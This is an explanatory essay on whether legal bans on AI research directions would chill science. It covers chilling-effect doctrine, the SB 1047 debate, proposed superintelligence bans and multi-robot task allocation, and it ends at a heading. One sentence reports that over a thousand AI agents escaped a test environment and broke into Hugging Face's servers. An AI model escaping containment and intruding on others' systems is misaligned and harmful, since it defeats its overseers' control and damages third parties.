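# Would Banning Particular AI Research Directions Chill Science?

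## Kinds of research restriction and what a chilling effect is

Campaigners, legislators and some researchers want the law to stop certain lines of research on artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear the work will produce AI that people cannot control. Others fear that such bans would also deter scientists from harmless and useful research, an outcome that lawyers call a chilling effect.

In 2026 the dispute reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether such a ban would chill science depends a good deal on what it forbids, because the word "ban" covers very different rules.

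### What a restriction can touch

A use ban forbids people to deploy or possess something but leaves research on the underlying methods lawful. The EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices*, for example, bans placing certain systems on the European market or putting them into service, including systems that manipulate people with subliminal techniques. *Recital 25*, in the Act's preamble, says the Act should respect freedom of science, and the Act correspondingly exempts systems made solely for scientific research and development. That exemption remains in the July 2026 version of the text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published with the amendments marked.

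A development ban applies earlier, when a product is being made. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders and the US representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. In many fields a ban on a product leaves the science mostly unaffected, because researchers can do the science without making the product. A physicist, for example, can study nuclear fission without building a bomb. The two are harder to separate in machine learning, because the usual way to test a training method is to train a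 model with it, and that model may be the forbidden product.

Some proposals would restrict the research method itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit research into AI algorithms that advances towards superintelligence, along with research that could undermine the treaty's inspections. They argue that limiting computing power would not be enough on its own, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. Doing the prohibited research would violate the ban even if no one built a finished system.

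A government can also allow research but restrict its publication or teaching. The clearest current examples are laws in some US states that prohibit teaching critical race theory, an academic account of how law and institutions sustain racial inequality. *Chill* (2026), an article in the Texas Law Review, treats those laws as a test case for free-speech doctrine. A comparable AI rule would prohibit publishing the code for a training method or teaching the method in a graduate course.

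Restrictions can also target funding. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, the Sanders–Casar bill says that no person may "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system that it covers, so a foundation could break the law by funding one. Governments can achieve some of the same effect without a criminal statute by declining to award grants.

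Restrictions on inputs limit access to what researchers need, above all computing power. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these specialised AI processors cost about $500,000 in 2025. A medical laboratory with 20 of them would have to accept monitoring, regardless of what it studied.

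These categories overlap, and one bill can fall into several of them. Restrictions also differ in whether and how they end. Besides its permanent ban, the Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus prefers a third arrangement, and in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he endorsed wording that would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. These differences matter to scientists because a laboratory may be able to wait out a two-year pause, while a permanent ban would end their careers in the subject.

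### Where the idea of a chilling effect comes from

The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American free-speech law. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) traces its modern use to a 1951 article by the legal scholar Paul Freund. The US Supreme Court then adopted it in cases about laws aimed at suspected communists, which is why Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Chilling Effect* places the doctrine's origin in the McCarthy era.

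The best-known statement of the idea is in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Alabama's libel law required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual assertion or risk almost unlimited damages. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", holding back even true criticism because they doubted they could prove it in court or feared the expense of trying.

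Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) turned this reasoning into a theory, and lawyers still treat the article as the classic analysis. In Penney's account, the theory starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Someone who knows an act is lawful must still consider the chance that a court will rule otherwise, and the cost of a defence even if the court rules correctly. The feared punishment could be a fine, prison or civil liability, but Schauer also included the loss of a government benefit, which for a scientist could mean a grant. Schauer distinguished "benign deterrence", where a law discourages the conduct it is aimed at, from an "invidious chilling" of conduct that the law protects.

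In science, a chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear that the authorities may treat it as unlawful or that it may soon become unlawful. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which almost any burden of regulation can be called a chilling effect.

The evidence for chilling effects is also thinner than the idea's fame suggests. Penney reports that the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick, after surveying court decisions and scholarship in 2013, called the empirical basis for claims of chilling "flimsy". Penney thinks the effects are real but that fear of punishment explains only part of them. On Penney's account, people who feel uncertain conform to what others seem to approve of, so a chill changes what people do as well as silencing them. If that holds for scientists, a group that drops a suspect topic will take up a safer one and publish as much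 as before, so a count of its papers would not reveal the chill. Penney also cites the legal scholar Dru Stevenson, who argued that when the law seems unknowable, some people become too cautious and others stop caring about the consequences at all.

### Effects on the target, on nearby work, and before any ban exists

If the Sanders–Casar bill became law and a company shut down its superintelligence project, the shutdown would be an intended effect of the law. Calling it a chilling effect assumes that the project should have continued. Opponents of a ban sometimes count every abandoned project as damage to science, but supporters can reasonably object that a ban has to stop some projects to serve any purpose.

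A ban can also deter lawful work close to what it forbids. Consider a university group that works on neural architecture search, which is software that looks for better neural network designs. The group has no plan to build superintelligence and no budget for it. But its software automates a small part of AI research, and the bill lists the capacity to automate AI research among the precursors to superintelligence. A court might well find the project lawful, but the group's members would have to proceed without knowing that. The bill carries up to 20 years in prison, and according to Reason, its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If the group drops a project that a court would have found lawful, science loses work that nobody meant to forbid.

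People may also react to a ban that does not exist. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the US representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" on the same subject for the next Congress. Neither announcement made any research unlawful. But a doctoral student who chooses a topic in 2026 will be looking for a job around 2031, and could reasonably avoid a subject that might be criminal by then.

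The effects of an expected ban are hard to study because behaviour may change well before the law does. Comparing the years before and after enactment could show little difference because the scientists had already left. An expected ban can also deter both the research it targets and related research it doesn't cover, so a fall in publications after an announcement does not prove harm until someone has checked which work disappeared.

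Courts disagree about how much weight to give the mere prospect of interference. The European Court of Human Rights has found danger in "the very possibility of interference" with thought and opinion, in a judgment against Turkey quoted in a factsheet from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025). The US Supreme Court has been less receptive. *Chill* describes how it has turned away plaintiffs who could show only a "subjective" chill but allowed suits by others who faced a credible threat of prosecution. A student's guess about the law in 2031 would probably not be enough to bring a case in a US court, but it may still change what the student studies.

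### Vagueness and breadth

Critics often call a ban both vague and too broad, but these are different faults. A rule is vague if a reasonable person cannot tell which conduct it permits and which it forbids, as MTSU describes the legal test. A broad rule can be clear and still cover too much.

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez illustrates this with chess in *Extremely Broad Laws* (2019). The example of a vague rule is "Don't bring your queen out too early." Nobody can say in the abstract when "too early" ends, though an experienced player looking at an actual board usually can. "Never exchange your queen for a bishop" is clear to anyone who knows the game, but it is too broad. Players see the problem only when the exchange would produce immediate checkmate and the rule forbids it. Knowing the particular case thus tends to resolve vagueness and expose excessive breadth.

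A real case has the same structure. A US fishing captain who was under investigation had his crew throw undersized fish overboard, and prosecutors charged him under a corporate fraud statute that forbids destroying any "tangible object" to obstruct a federal inquiry. The Supreme Court ruled for him, finding the phrase ambiguous. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that a fish is plainly a tangible object and that the statute was very broad but also very clear.

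One clause of the Sanders–Casar bill is both vague and too broad. It covers systems with the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The word "greatly" is vague. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling is great. The word "automate" makes the clause broad. The sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI, so on the sponsors' account the clause would cover systems already in use. Reason presents this as an absurdity. A supporter could answer that the law ought to cover exactly those systems, and that disagreement is about what the law should do rather than what "automate" means.

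Vagueness and breadth therefore need different remedies. If a rule is vague, drafters can replace a word like "greatly" with a number, or an agency can offer advance rulings, which are official answers on whether a project is covered before the work starts. If a rule is too broad, an advance ruling only tells researchers sooner that their project is restricted. Drafters would need to add a carve-out, a clause that exempts named activities, or write a different rule. Clear wording doesn't settle whether a rule is too broad. The compute limit that Scher and colleagues propose is about as clear as a legal rule can be, but by their own figures it is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

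Strictly speaking, only some of the resulting loss is a chilling effect. Scientists who abandon harmless work because a broad ban clearly covers it are obeying the law, and the loss of that work is a direct effect of the ban. Vagueness causes a chilling effect by leading people to abandon lawful work. American free-speech lawyers also count breadth as a source of chill, with good reason in their field. Courts can strike down a statute that restricts substantially more speech than the Constitution allows. The Constitution protects the excess, so people who keep quiet are giving up lawful speech. How far research enjoys similar protection is a separate question. Breadth can also frighten people through enforcement. Brennan-Marquez warns that a rule covering much ordinary conduct lets officials choose whom to pursue.

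### Three positions

People debating research restrictions often don't separate the question of whether a restriction deters research beyond what it covers from the question of whether it is worth having anyway. Someone can expect a large chilling effect and still favour a ban, or expect none and oppose it.

Some people would leave every research direction open and let the law deal with harm. Reason magazine appeals to this principle when it complains that the Sanders–Casar bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Others would ban only harmful uses, as the EU AI Act broadly does. People take the same view when they want to outlaw autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, but would still allow research on how robots coordinate.

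The remaining camp, which includes Scher and colleagues, would stop some research outright. They accept that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. But they think superintelligence is an exception, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Marcus does not fit neatly into any of the camps. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, and has long wanted a federal AI agency, but he rejects a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI as "too broad".

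## The case for leaving every AI research direction open

Few people say outright that the law should never close a line of research. The view usually appears as opposition to a particular bill, and much of its current wording comes from the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent harm. It did not ban any research direction, yet professors and students warned that it would chill their work. People who object to compulsory safety tests on these grounds would presumably object more strongly to a ban, so their arguments apply to bans too, including one that is much older than the bill.

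### Nobody can tell which work will matter

Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) is the classic source for this argument. Polanyi, a physical chemist, was answering a British movement of the 1930s and 1940s that wanted to direct research towards public welfare. He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few of their pieces will fit together. The group works fastest when everyone can see the whole puzzle and looks for the next step that others have just made possible. A supervisor who directed every move would slow them down. Scientists cooperate in the same way by reading each other's published results, and nobody knows beforehand what the picture will be.

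On this view, banning a research direction also prevents later work that would have built on its results, possibly in fields that nobody had thought to connect with it. Nobody can list the lost discoveries afterwards, because they were never made.

Polanyi used relativity as his example. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel what technical uses Einstein's theory might have. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published it forty years earlier. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Polanyi concluded that science "can advance only by essentially unpredictable steps".

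The example is awkward for his side because the use that nobody foresaw was a weapon. If scientists cannot foresee the benefits of basic research, they cannot foresee its harms either, so ignorance alone does not favour leaving the research open. An opponent of bans must also believe that the surprises of science are good on balance, which has probably been true so far. But humanity's survival of past surprises is weak evidence about a technology that some people expect to kill everyone. Supporters of a superintelligence ban can add that superintelligence would not be a surprise, because several companies are openly trying to build it.

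Polanyi also claimed less than his admirers sometimes need. His argument concerns academic scientists who choose their own problems, and he set aside research in industrial and government laboratories. A company that trains a model to sell it is already steering research towards a purpose from outside science, which is what he objected to. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings about economic influence on science seriously but would put his main conclusions in a "more moderate form". Polanyi also accepted that a society could stop a whole branch of research, as the Soviet Union had done with genetics. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. This gives a reason to expect a ban to harm science to an unknown degree, but it doesn't show that the harm always exceeds the danger of the research.

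Supporters of limits also reply that academic freedom has never covered every method of inquiry. Universities do not let a psychologist experiment on people without their consent, however interesting the question. In their *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out that researchers in other fields sometimes decide that their own work poses more risks than benefits, and said the same may be true of some future AI research. Even Polanyi's republic of science had strict gatekeepers, and he observed that few laboratories would accept a student of extrasensory perception.

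Opponents of bans can argue that research ethics usually forbids a procedure but leaves the question open to anyone who finds an acceptable way to study it. If the only way to study a kind of AI is to build it, a ban on building it closes the question too. Opponents can also argue that scientists do their own gatekeeping and can reverse their decisions, whereas a statute is hard to repeal. This argument is weaker because Polanyi's gatekeepers judge whether work is plausible, valuable to science and original, and none of these tests concerns danger to people outside the laboratory.

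Opponents might also say that ethics rules protect people from harm during an experiment, while training and testing a model harms nobody. This became harder to argue in July 2026, when, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

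### General methods have good uses too

In a comment on SB 1047, the Stanford professor Surya Ganguli told California's governor to "regulate use cases." The comment appears beneath *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024), by Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues. The argument is that a training method does not determine what people will do with the resulting model. The same method might help one group design a drug and another plan a cyberattack. A law against cyberattacks applies only to the second group, but a law against the method stops both.

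Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made a similar case against the Sanders–Casar bill. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). A ban on the capability would give up all those benefits to prevent the dangerous uses.

Campaigners reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, favours "controllable AI tools" for specific problems in health, energy and education. This is a good answer if specialised tools can do the job by themselves, but a weaker one if they depend on general models. Cole Roberts told the governor that his company, which applies AI to healthcare, could not do its work without open-source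 AI. A ban that exempted existing models would let such a company continue, but might prevent it from ever getting a better model.

Russell and colleagues raised a harder problem for anyone who wants to regulate only uses. They asked what the "application" is when someone with no regard for the law uses a model to cause massive damage. A rule against misuse works by threatening users, so it does little to stop those who ignore threats. A developer also cannot take back a model after publishing its weights, the trained numbers that make it work.

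The argument from generality is therefore strongest for harms such as fraud, where each offence is limited and the police can usually pursue the offender afterwards. It is much weaker if a single misuse could be catastrophic. It hardly addresses the fear behind the superintelligence bans, that a system might cause such harm without anyone choosing to misuse it.

### Why researchers stay far from the line

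Researchers who work close to a banned area bear nearly all the legal risk, while other people receive most of the benefit of the research. A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows why this could make researchers too cautious.

Suppose a topic is worth B to a researcher, compared with the next best topic. Let p be the probability that the authorities will judge the work unlawful, and L the loss to the researcher if they do. The researcher drops the topic when

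p × L > B, which is the same as p > B / L.

With B = 10 and L = 200, a researcher will drop the project if they think the chance that it is unlawful is above 10 / 200, or 5%. Even a researcher who is 94% sure that the work is lawful will give it up, because the expected loss is 6% of 200, or 12, and the benefit is only 10.

Suppose the project is also worth 90 to everyone else. A researcher who counted that benefit too would weigh 100 against the risk and continue until the doubt reached 50%. But scientists capture little of the value of a discovery, so they have little reason to run legal risks for it. They therefore drop projects with a doubt between 5% and 50%, even though the total benefit of those projects is larger than the expected loss.

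Heavier penalties make this worse. Gizmodo reported that under the Sanders–Casar proposal, a company caught trying to build superintelligence would face forced dissolution, and its leaders would face prison. If L rises from 200 to 2,000, the break-even doubt falls to 0.5%, and few lawyers would promise a client that much certainty.

A vague legal line deters people who work near it, so the amount of lost research depends on where legislators put the line as well as on how clearly they draw it. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), industry groups complained that the bill's "regulatory ambiguity" would chill investment and innovation. For example, the bill covered models that had cost $100 million, as calculated from an "average market price" of computing that the groups thought developers could hardly determine. This would be a problem for a company planning to spend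 $95 million, but a university group with a budget of $1 million would know that the bill didn't cover it, whatever the market price.

Supporters of a ban can accept the model and change its inputs. If the worst penalty is a fine that costs the researcher 50, the break-even value of p rises to 20%. An advance ruling can bring p close to zero for a project that the law permits. So the model is a better argument against harsh and vague bans than against bans in general.

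They can also point out that research may harm the public as well as benefit it. Suppose the same project has a 1% chance of doing 20,000 worth of damage to other people. The expected damage is 200, twice the project's total benefit, but a researcher who faces no penalty and stands to gain 10 will go ahead. Russell and colleagues made this argument about companies, saying that someone always pays for the damage and that the law should put the cost on whoever can best prevent the harm.

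They overstated it, though, when they wrote that if liability makes a developer decide against releasing a model, "that could only be because the developer itself believes the risk" of catastrophe is too high. Schauer's theory of legal error supplies another possible reason. A developer may be confident that the model is safe but doubt that a court will agree.

### A ban that may never come

The same approach can describe a student who fears a future law. Suppose the student's topic has a 5% chance of being banned each year. The chance of getting through a five-year doctorate without a ban is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the student has nearly a one in four chance of losing the topic before finishing. The risk grows if the student hopes to spend several more years in the subject.

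| Yearly chance of a ban | Chance of no ban in 5 years | Chance of no ban in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |

The loss here is smaller than in the previous example, because a student who stops when the law takes effect will not go to prison. The student mostly loses years of training that have become useless. With a benefit of 10 and a 23% chance of a ban, the student should avoid the topic if that loss is greater than about 44. The loss of a half-finished thesis could easily be more than four times the gain from studying a favourite topic instead of a second choice.

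But the 5% is a guess, and it may well be too high for the current proposals. Gizmodo called the Sanders–Casar bill a long shot under the present US administration. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, and that the government answered that this was not the right approach. A ban would also have to cover the student's own topic. If the yearly chance of some ban is 5%, and only one ban in ten would cover the topic, the yearly risk is 0.5% and the chance of finishing unaffected by a ban is about 98%. But the risk is unlikely to stay constant, since one serious accident could change the politics within weeks.

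Students have to judge the scope of a future ban from what campaigners say about it, and campaigners are not always exact. The October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on the "development" of superintelligence. A scientist who signed it described it in Asia Times as a call for "superintelligence research to stop". A student who works on the theory of such systems would have reason to fear the second version but perhaps not the first. Campaigners could easily reduce this fear by saying which research they would leave alone.

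The argument that even the prospect of a ban deters research is also too broad on its own. Any serious proposal to regulate something gives someone a reason to change their plans, but nobody concludes that legislatures should stop discussing new laws. Only evidence can settle how strongly scientists react to such prospects, and most of that evidence comes from other fields, such as biology.

### Whether bans would hurt safety research

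Some critics of SB 1047 thought it would damage safety research, the work its supporters most wanted. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote under the veto letter that open-source development is essential for AI research, "including work on AI safety". A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, made the same point about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers in that field need to inspect and alter a model's parts. They can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone may download, but usually not with one a company offers only through a website. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* said the bill would "thwart advancements in safety and security".

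The argument is stronger against an outright ban. To learn whether a method of control works on very capable AI, researchers have to test it on such AI or something close to it. If the law forbids these systems, safety researchers have to study weaker ones and hope that the results carry over. The October 2025 statement would keep its prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely. If the prohibition also stopped the experiments that could produce that consensus, it would become permanent in practice.

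Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, saw a different danger in SB 1047. Developers would have had to guess what courts would later call reasonable care, and the safest course would have been to do what everyone else did. A company that tried a new safety technique and failed would look more careless than one that had followed custom. Chilson predicted a "monoculture" in which safety practice stopped improving. This fits Penney's view that uncertain people conform. The lack of improvement would be hard to detect, since every company would still be doing safety work.

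By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote in an opinion article for Fortune (2024) that the bill would encourage research and development in AI safety. Russell and colleagues reasoned that a company that might have to pay for a catastrophe has a motive to fund ways of preventing one, and must keep its methods up to date because the standard of care changes with the science. Both predictions could come true at different companies. A leading developer with much to lose might invest in new methods while smaller ones copied them.

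The disagreement over open models was narrower than it looked. The letter that the R Street Institute published said that SB 1047 would not ban any existing open-source model, but warned of a gradual end to open models near the frontier. Russell and colleagues, many of whom used open models every day, accepted that some future models might not be released and thought this was right where the risks were unreasonable. Safety researchers would have kept the open models they had but perhaps gone without some newer ones. That loss matters less if findings about older models also hold for newer ones.

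Supporters of a superintelligence ban reply that the safety research it would block is less urgent, because as long as the ban works there is no superintelligence to make safe. That is fair if the ban is permanent, but if it is meant to end, the research is still needed and the drafters would have to write an exemption for it. This is difficult because work that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too, and a laboratory could describe much of its ordinary work as safety research.

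### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which was more than any existing model had taken. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan before training, test whether the models could cause catastrophic harm, and remain able to shut them down.

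The best-known academic critic of California's AI bill was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, who called it a "death knell" for academic AI. In August, Li (2024) predicted in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* that developers would "pull back and act defensively" because they could not foresee every misuse of their models. She also argued that the shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch, would make programmers hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete, and that universities depend on such models for teaching and research.

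Faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, as did postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. According to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, the signers feared a chilling effect on the release of open models and thought the bill's exemptions for those models were insufficient. They also called the forecasting of AI risk "unscientific". Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, agreed that the science of AI safety was too young to support such rules. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

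Li conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but she worried that they would cross it if governments gave universities far more computing power. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA, described a more immediate, indirect danger in a comment on the veto letter: open-source developers rely on models that large organisations train, and the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to publish them. In the terms of the deterrence model, the legal risk falls entirely on the university's supplier. A company may also earn little from giving a model away, in which case its B is small and a slight legal risk could stop the release. This is the most convincing version of the academic complaint, because it applies even if no academic is ever prosecuted.

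Supporters answered that the critics had misdescribed the bill. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the duty to shut a model down applied only while the developer possessed it, so it ended when the developer released the model openly. He also argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never legislate. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and stressed that companies would not need a licence.

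Russell and colleagues list three conditions that would all have to be met before a developer paid damages. The model would have to be above both thresholds and cause or materially enable mass casualties, $500 million in damage or equally grave harm. The harm would have to be of a kind that a search engine or a weaker model could not have enabled just as well. And the developer would have to have failed to take reasonable care. A graduate student could hardly meet even the first condition.

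If Wiener was right about the shutdown duty, one of Li's main fears was unfounded. But if a leading computer scientist could read the bill too broadly, so could a student, and researchers act on what they believe a law says. Critics who repeat the broadest reading of a bill may therefore add to the chill they warn about.

At least one company said it was already reacting to the prospect of the bill becoming law. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote under the veto letter that the firm had begun moving its corporate offices out of California. By Wiener's account, the move would have achieved little, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. Moving an office is also different from abandoning research, so the example doesn't show any loss to science.

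Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, after Li and the University of California researchers had published their objections. He removed a proposed new regulator and the threat of perjury charges, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". The legislature passed the amended bill by wide margins at the end of August.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, mostly for reasons other than chilled research. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good, but insisted that California must adopt safety protocols.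 His main objection is hard to reconcile with Li's, because a law that also covered dangerous smaller models would reach universities much sooner than SB 1047 would have done.

Newsom then asked Li to help lead a group that would propose new safeguards. Her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune's report on the veto (2024), so she also had an interest in the rules as a developer. The group published its final report in June 2025. The California State Senate says Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's recommendations. SB 53 requires large companies to disclose their safety practices and became law in September 2025. Because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody can check whether open releases would have largely stopped, as its academic critics predicted.

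### Who makes the argument against the superintelligence bans

No academic campaign of similar size seems to have formed against the superintelligence bans of 2025 and 2026. The clearest statements of the case come from outside academia. Castro, who runs a think tank, replied to the Sanders–Casar proposal the day it was announced, when the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders was still calling it "forthcoming legislation". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion article in an online magazine, called a ban on superintelligence research "misguided and potentially dangerous". Three of the most prominent academics, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, took the other side by signing the October 2025 statement.

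Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is the closest to an academic critic of the Sanders–Casar bill, because he thinks a permanent ban is too broad. But he signed the academics' letter in favour of SB 1047 and could accept a pause, so he does not believe every research direction should stay open. Academics may be quiet because they agree with the bans, or because they don't expect them to pass. By contrast, SB 1047 had already passed the state senate by 32 votes to 1 when Li wrote against it, and researchers had good reason to expect it to become law soon.

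## Why the same multi-robot methods serve rescue teams and weapons

Multi-robot decision-making is a good test case for the argument that banning a method also stops its peaceful uses. Researchers in this field write rules that let several robots divide tasks, plan and act together, often without a central controller. The same rules could help a fire service search a flooded town or an army attack a column of vehicles.

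Most of the work is mathematics and simulation. A researcher typically devises a rule, proves something about it, runs it on thousands of simulated problems, and perhaps then tries it on a few real robots. For example, *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compares six methods by giving four simulated robots ten places to visit on a 19-by-19 grid. It calls each place a "target", meaning only a location that some robot has to reach.

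### Dividing up the work

Suppose two robots have to do two tasks, one each, and the cost of a task is the minutes it takes to get there.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 4 | 6 |
| Robot B | 5 | 9 |

The simplest auction accepts the lowest bid first. Robot A bids 4 minutes for task 1, the lowest bid in the table, and wins it. Robot B then gets task 2, which takes it 9 minutes, for a total of 13. The only other assignment gives task 2 to A for 6 minutes and task 1 to B for 5, for a total of 11. The auction doesn't find this better assignment because its rule doesn't account for the task the losing robot must do instead. B should get task 1 because losing it adds four minutes to B's time but only two to A's.

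A better auction adds a penalty to the task that both robots bid for. If the auctioneer adds 3 minutes to task 1, A's bid for it rises to 7, so A takes task 2 at 6. B's bid for task 1 rises to 8, which is still less than its 9 for task 2, so B keeps task 1. The penalty changes only the bids, and the actual travel time totals 11 minutes.

Ten robots can be matched one-to-one with ten tasks in 3,628,800 ways, too many to check by hand. The Hungarian method, a standard procedure for such problems, finds the best one without trying them all. The problem gets much harder when a robot can do several tasks in a row, because the travel each task requires then depends on where the robot has just been. This is a travelling salesman problem with several salesmen, and no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly.

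### Coordination without a central controller

A central computer could run the auction, but if it breaks or a robot loses contact with it, the plan fails. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes an auction that needs no central computer. Each robot keeps its own list of the best bid so far on every task. It bids on the task that suits it best among those where it can beat the listed bid, then swaps lists with its neighbours. A robot that has been outbid drops the task and bids on another. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about how robots score tasks, the lists come to agree and no two robots keep the same task.

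In the example, both robots bid on task 1, B drops out after they swap lists, and the total is 13 again. The team no longer needs a controller, but its plan is worse. Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026) note in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* that the version in which robots bid on several tasks is guaranteed to achieve at least half the best possible result when the goal is to maximise reward. The guarantee is much weaker when the goal is to minimise cost. If B's cost for task 2 were 900 instead of 9, the simple auction would still give task 1 to A, and the total would be 904 when 11 was possible.

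Such disasters are rare in practice. Rodriguez and colleagues ran the standard method on 4,000 simulated problems and divided the lowest possible cost by the cost it achieved. The median was 81–84%, close to the 85% (11/13) in the example. Their own method, in which robots bid on groups of nearby tasks, reached about 97%. But they assumed that every robot could always communicate with every other.

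Lott and Honary tested what happens when messages get lost. A robot that misses the message that a task is finished may repeat it. Three of their six methods stopped producing reliable plans as the radio links got worse, while two others, one of them built on the Hungarian method, stayed reliable in every condition. Both rescue teams and armies would want those two methods, because rubble blocks radio signals and an enemy will try to jam them.

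Coverage control solves a different problem, which is how to spread robots over an area. In *Coverage control for mobile sensing networks* (Cortés, Martínez and colleagues, 2002), each robot covers the points closer to it than to any other robot. It moves towards the centre of that region, the boundaries shift, and it moves again. Suppose two robots on a 12-kilometre road start at kilometres 0 and 4. The boundary between them is at 2, so the centres of their regions are at 1 and 7. Once they reach those points, the boundary is at 4 and the new centres are at 2 and 8. They eventually settle at 3 and 9, where no point on the road is more than three kilometres from a robot.

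The road example treats every kilometre alike. In general the robots try to reduce

H = Σᵢ ∫ |q − pᵢ|² φ(q) dq,

where pᵢ is the position of robot i and the integral runs over all the points q in its region. The function φ is a map of how much each point matters, and it pulls the robots towards the important places. They always settle somewhere, though not always in the best arrangement. Cortés and colleagues describe φ as the probability that some event takes place at a point, and *Online Estimation and Coverage Control with Heterogeneous Sensing Information* (2021) treats it as the demand for sensing there. Neither definition depends on what the event is.

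### Planning with partial information

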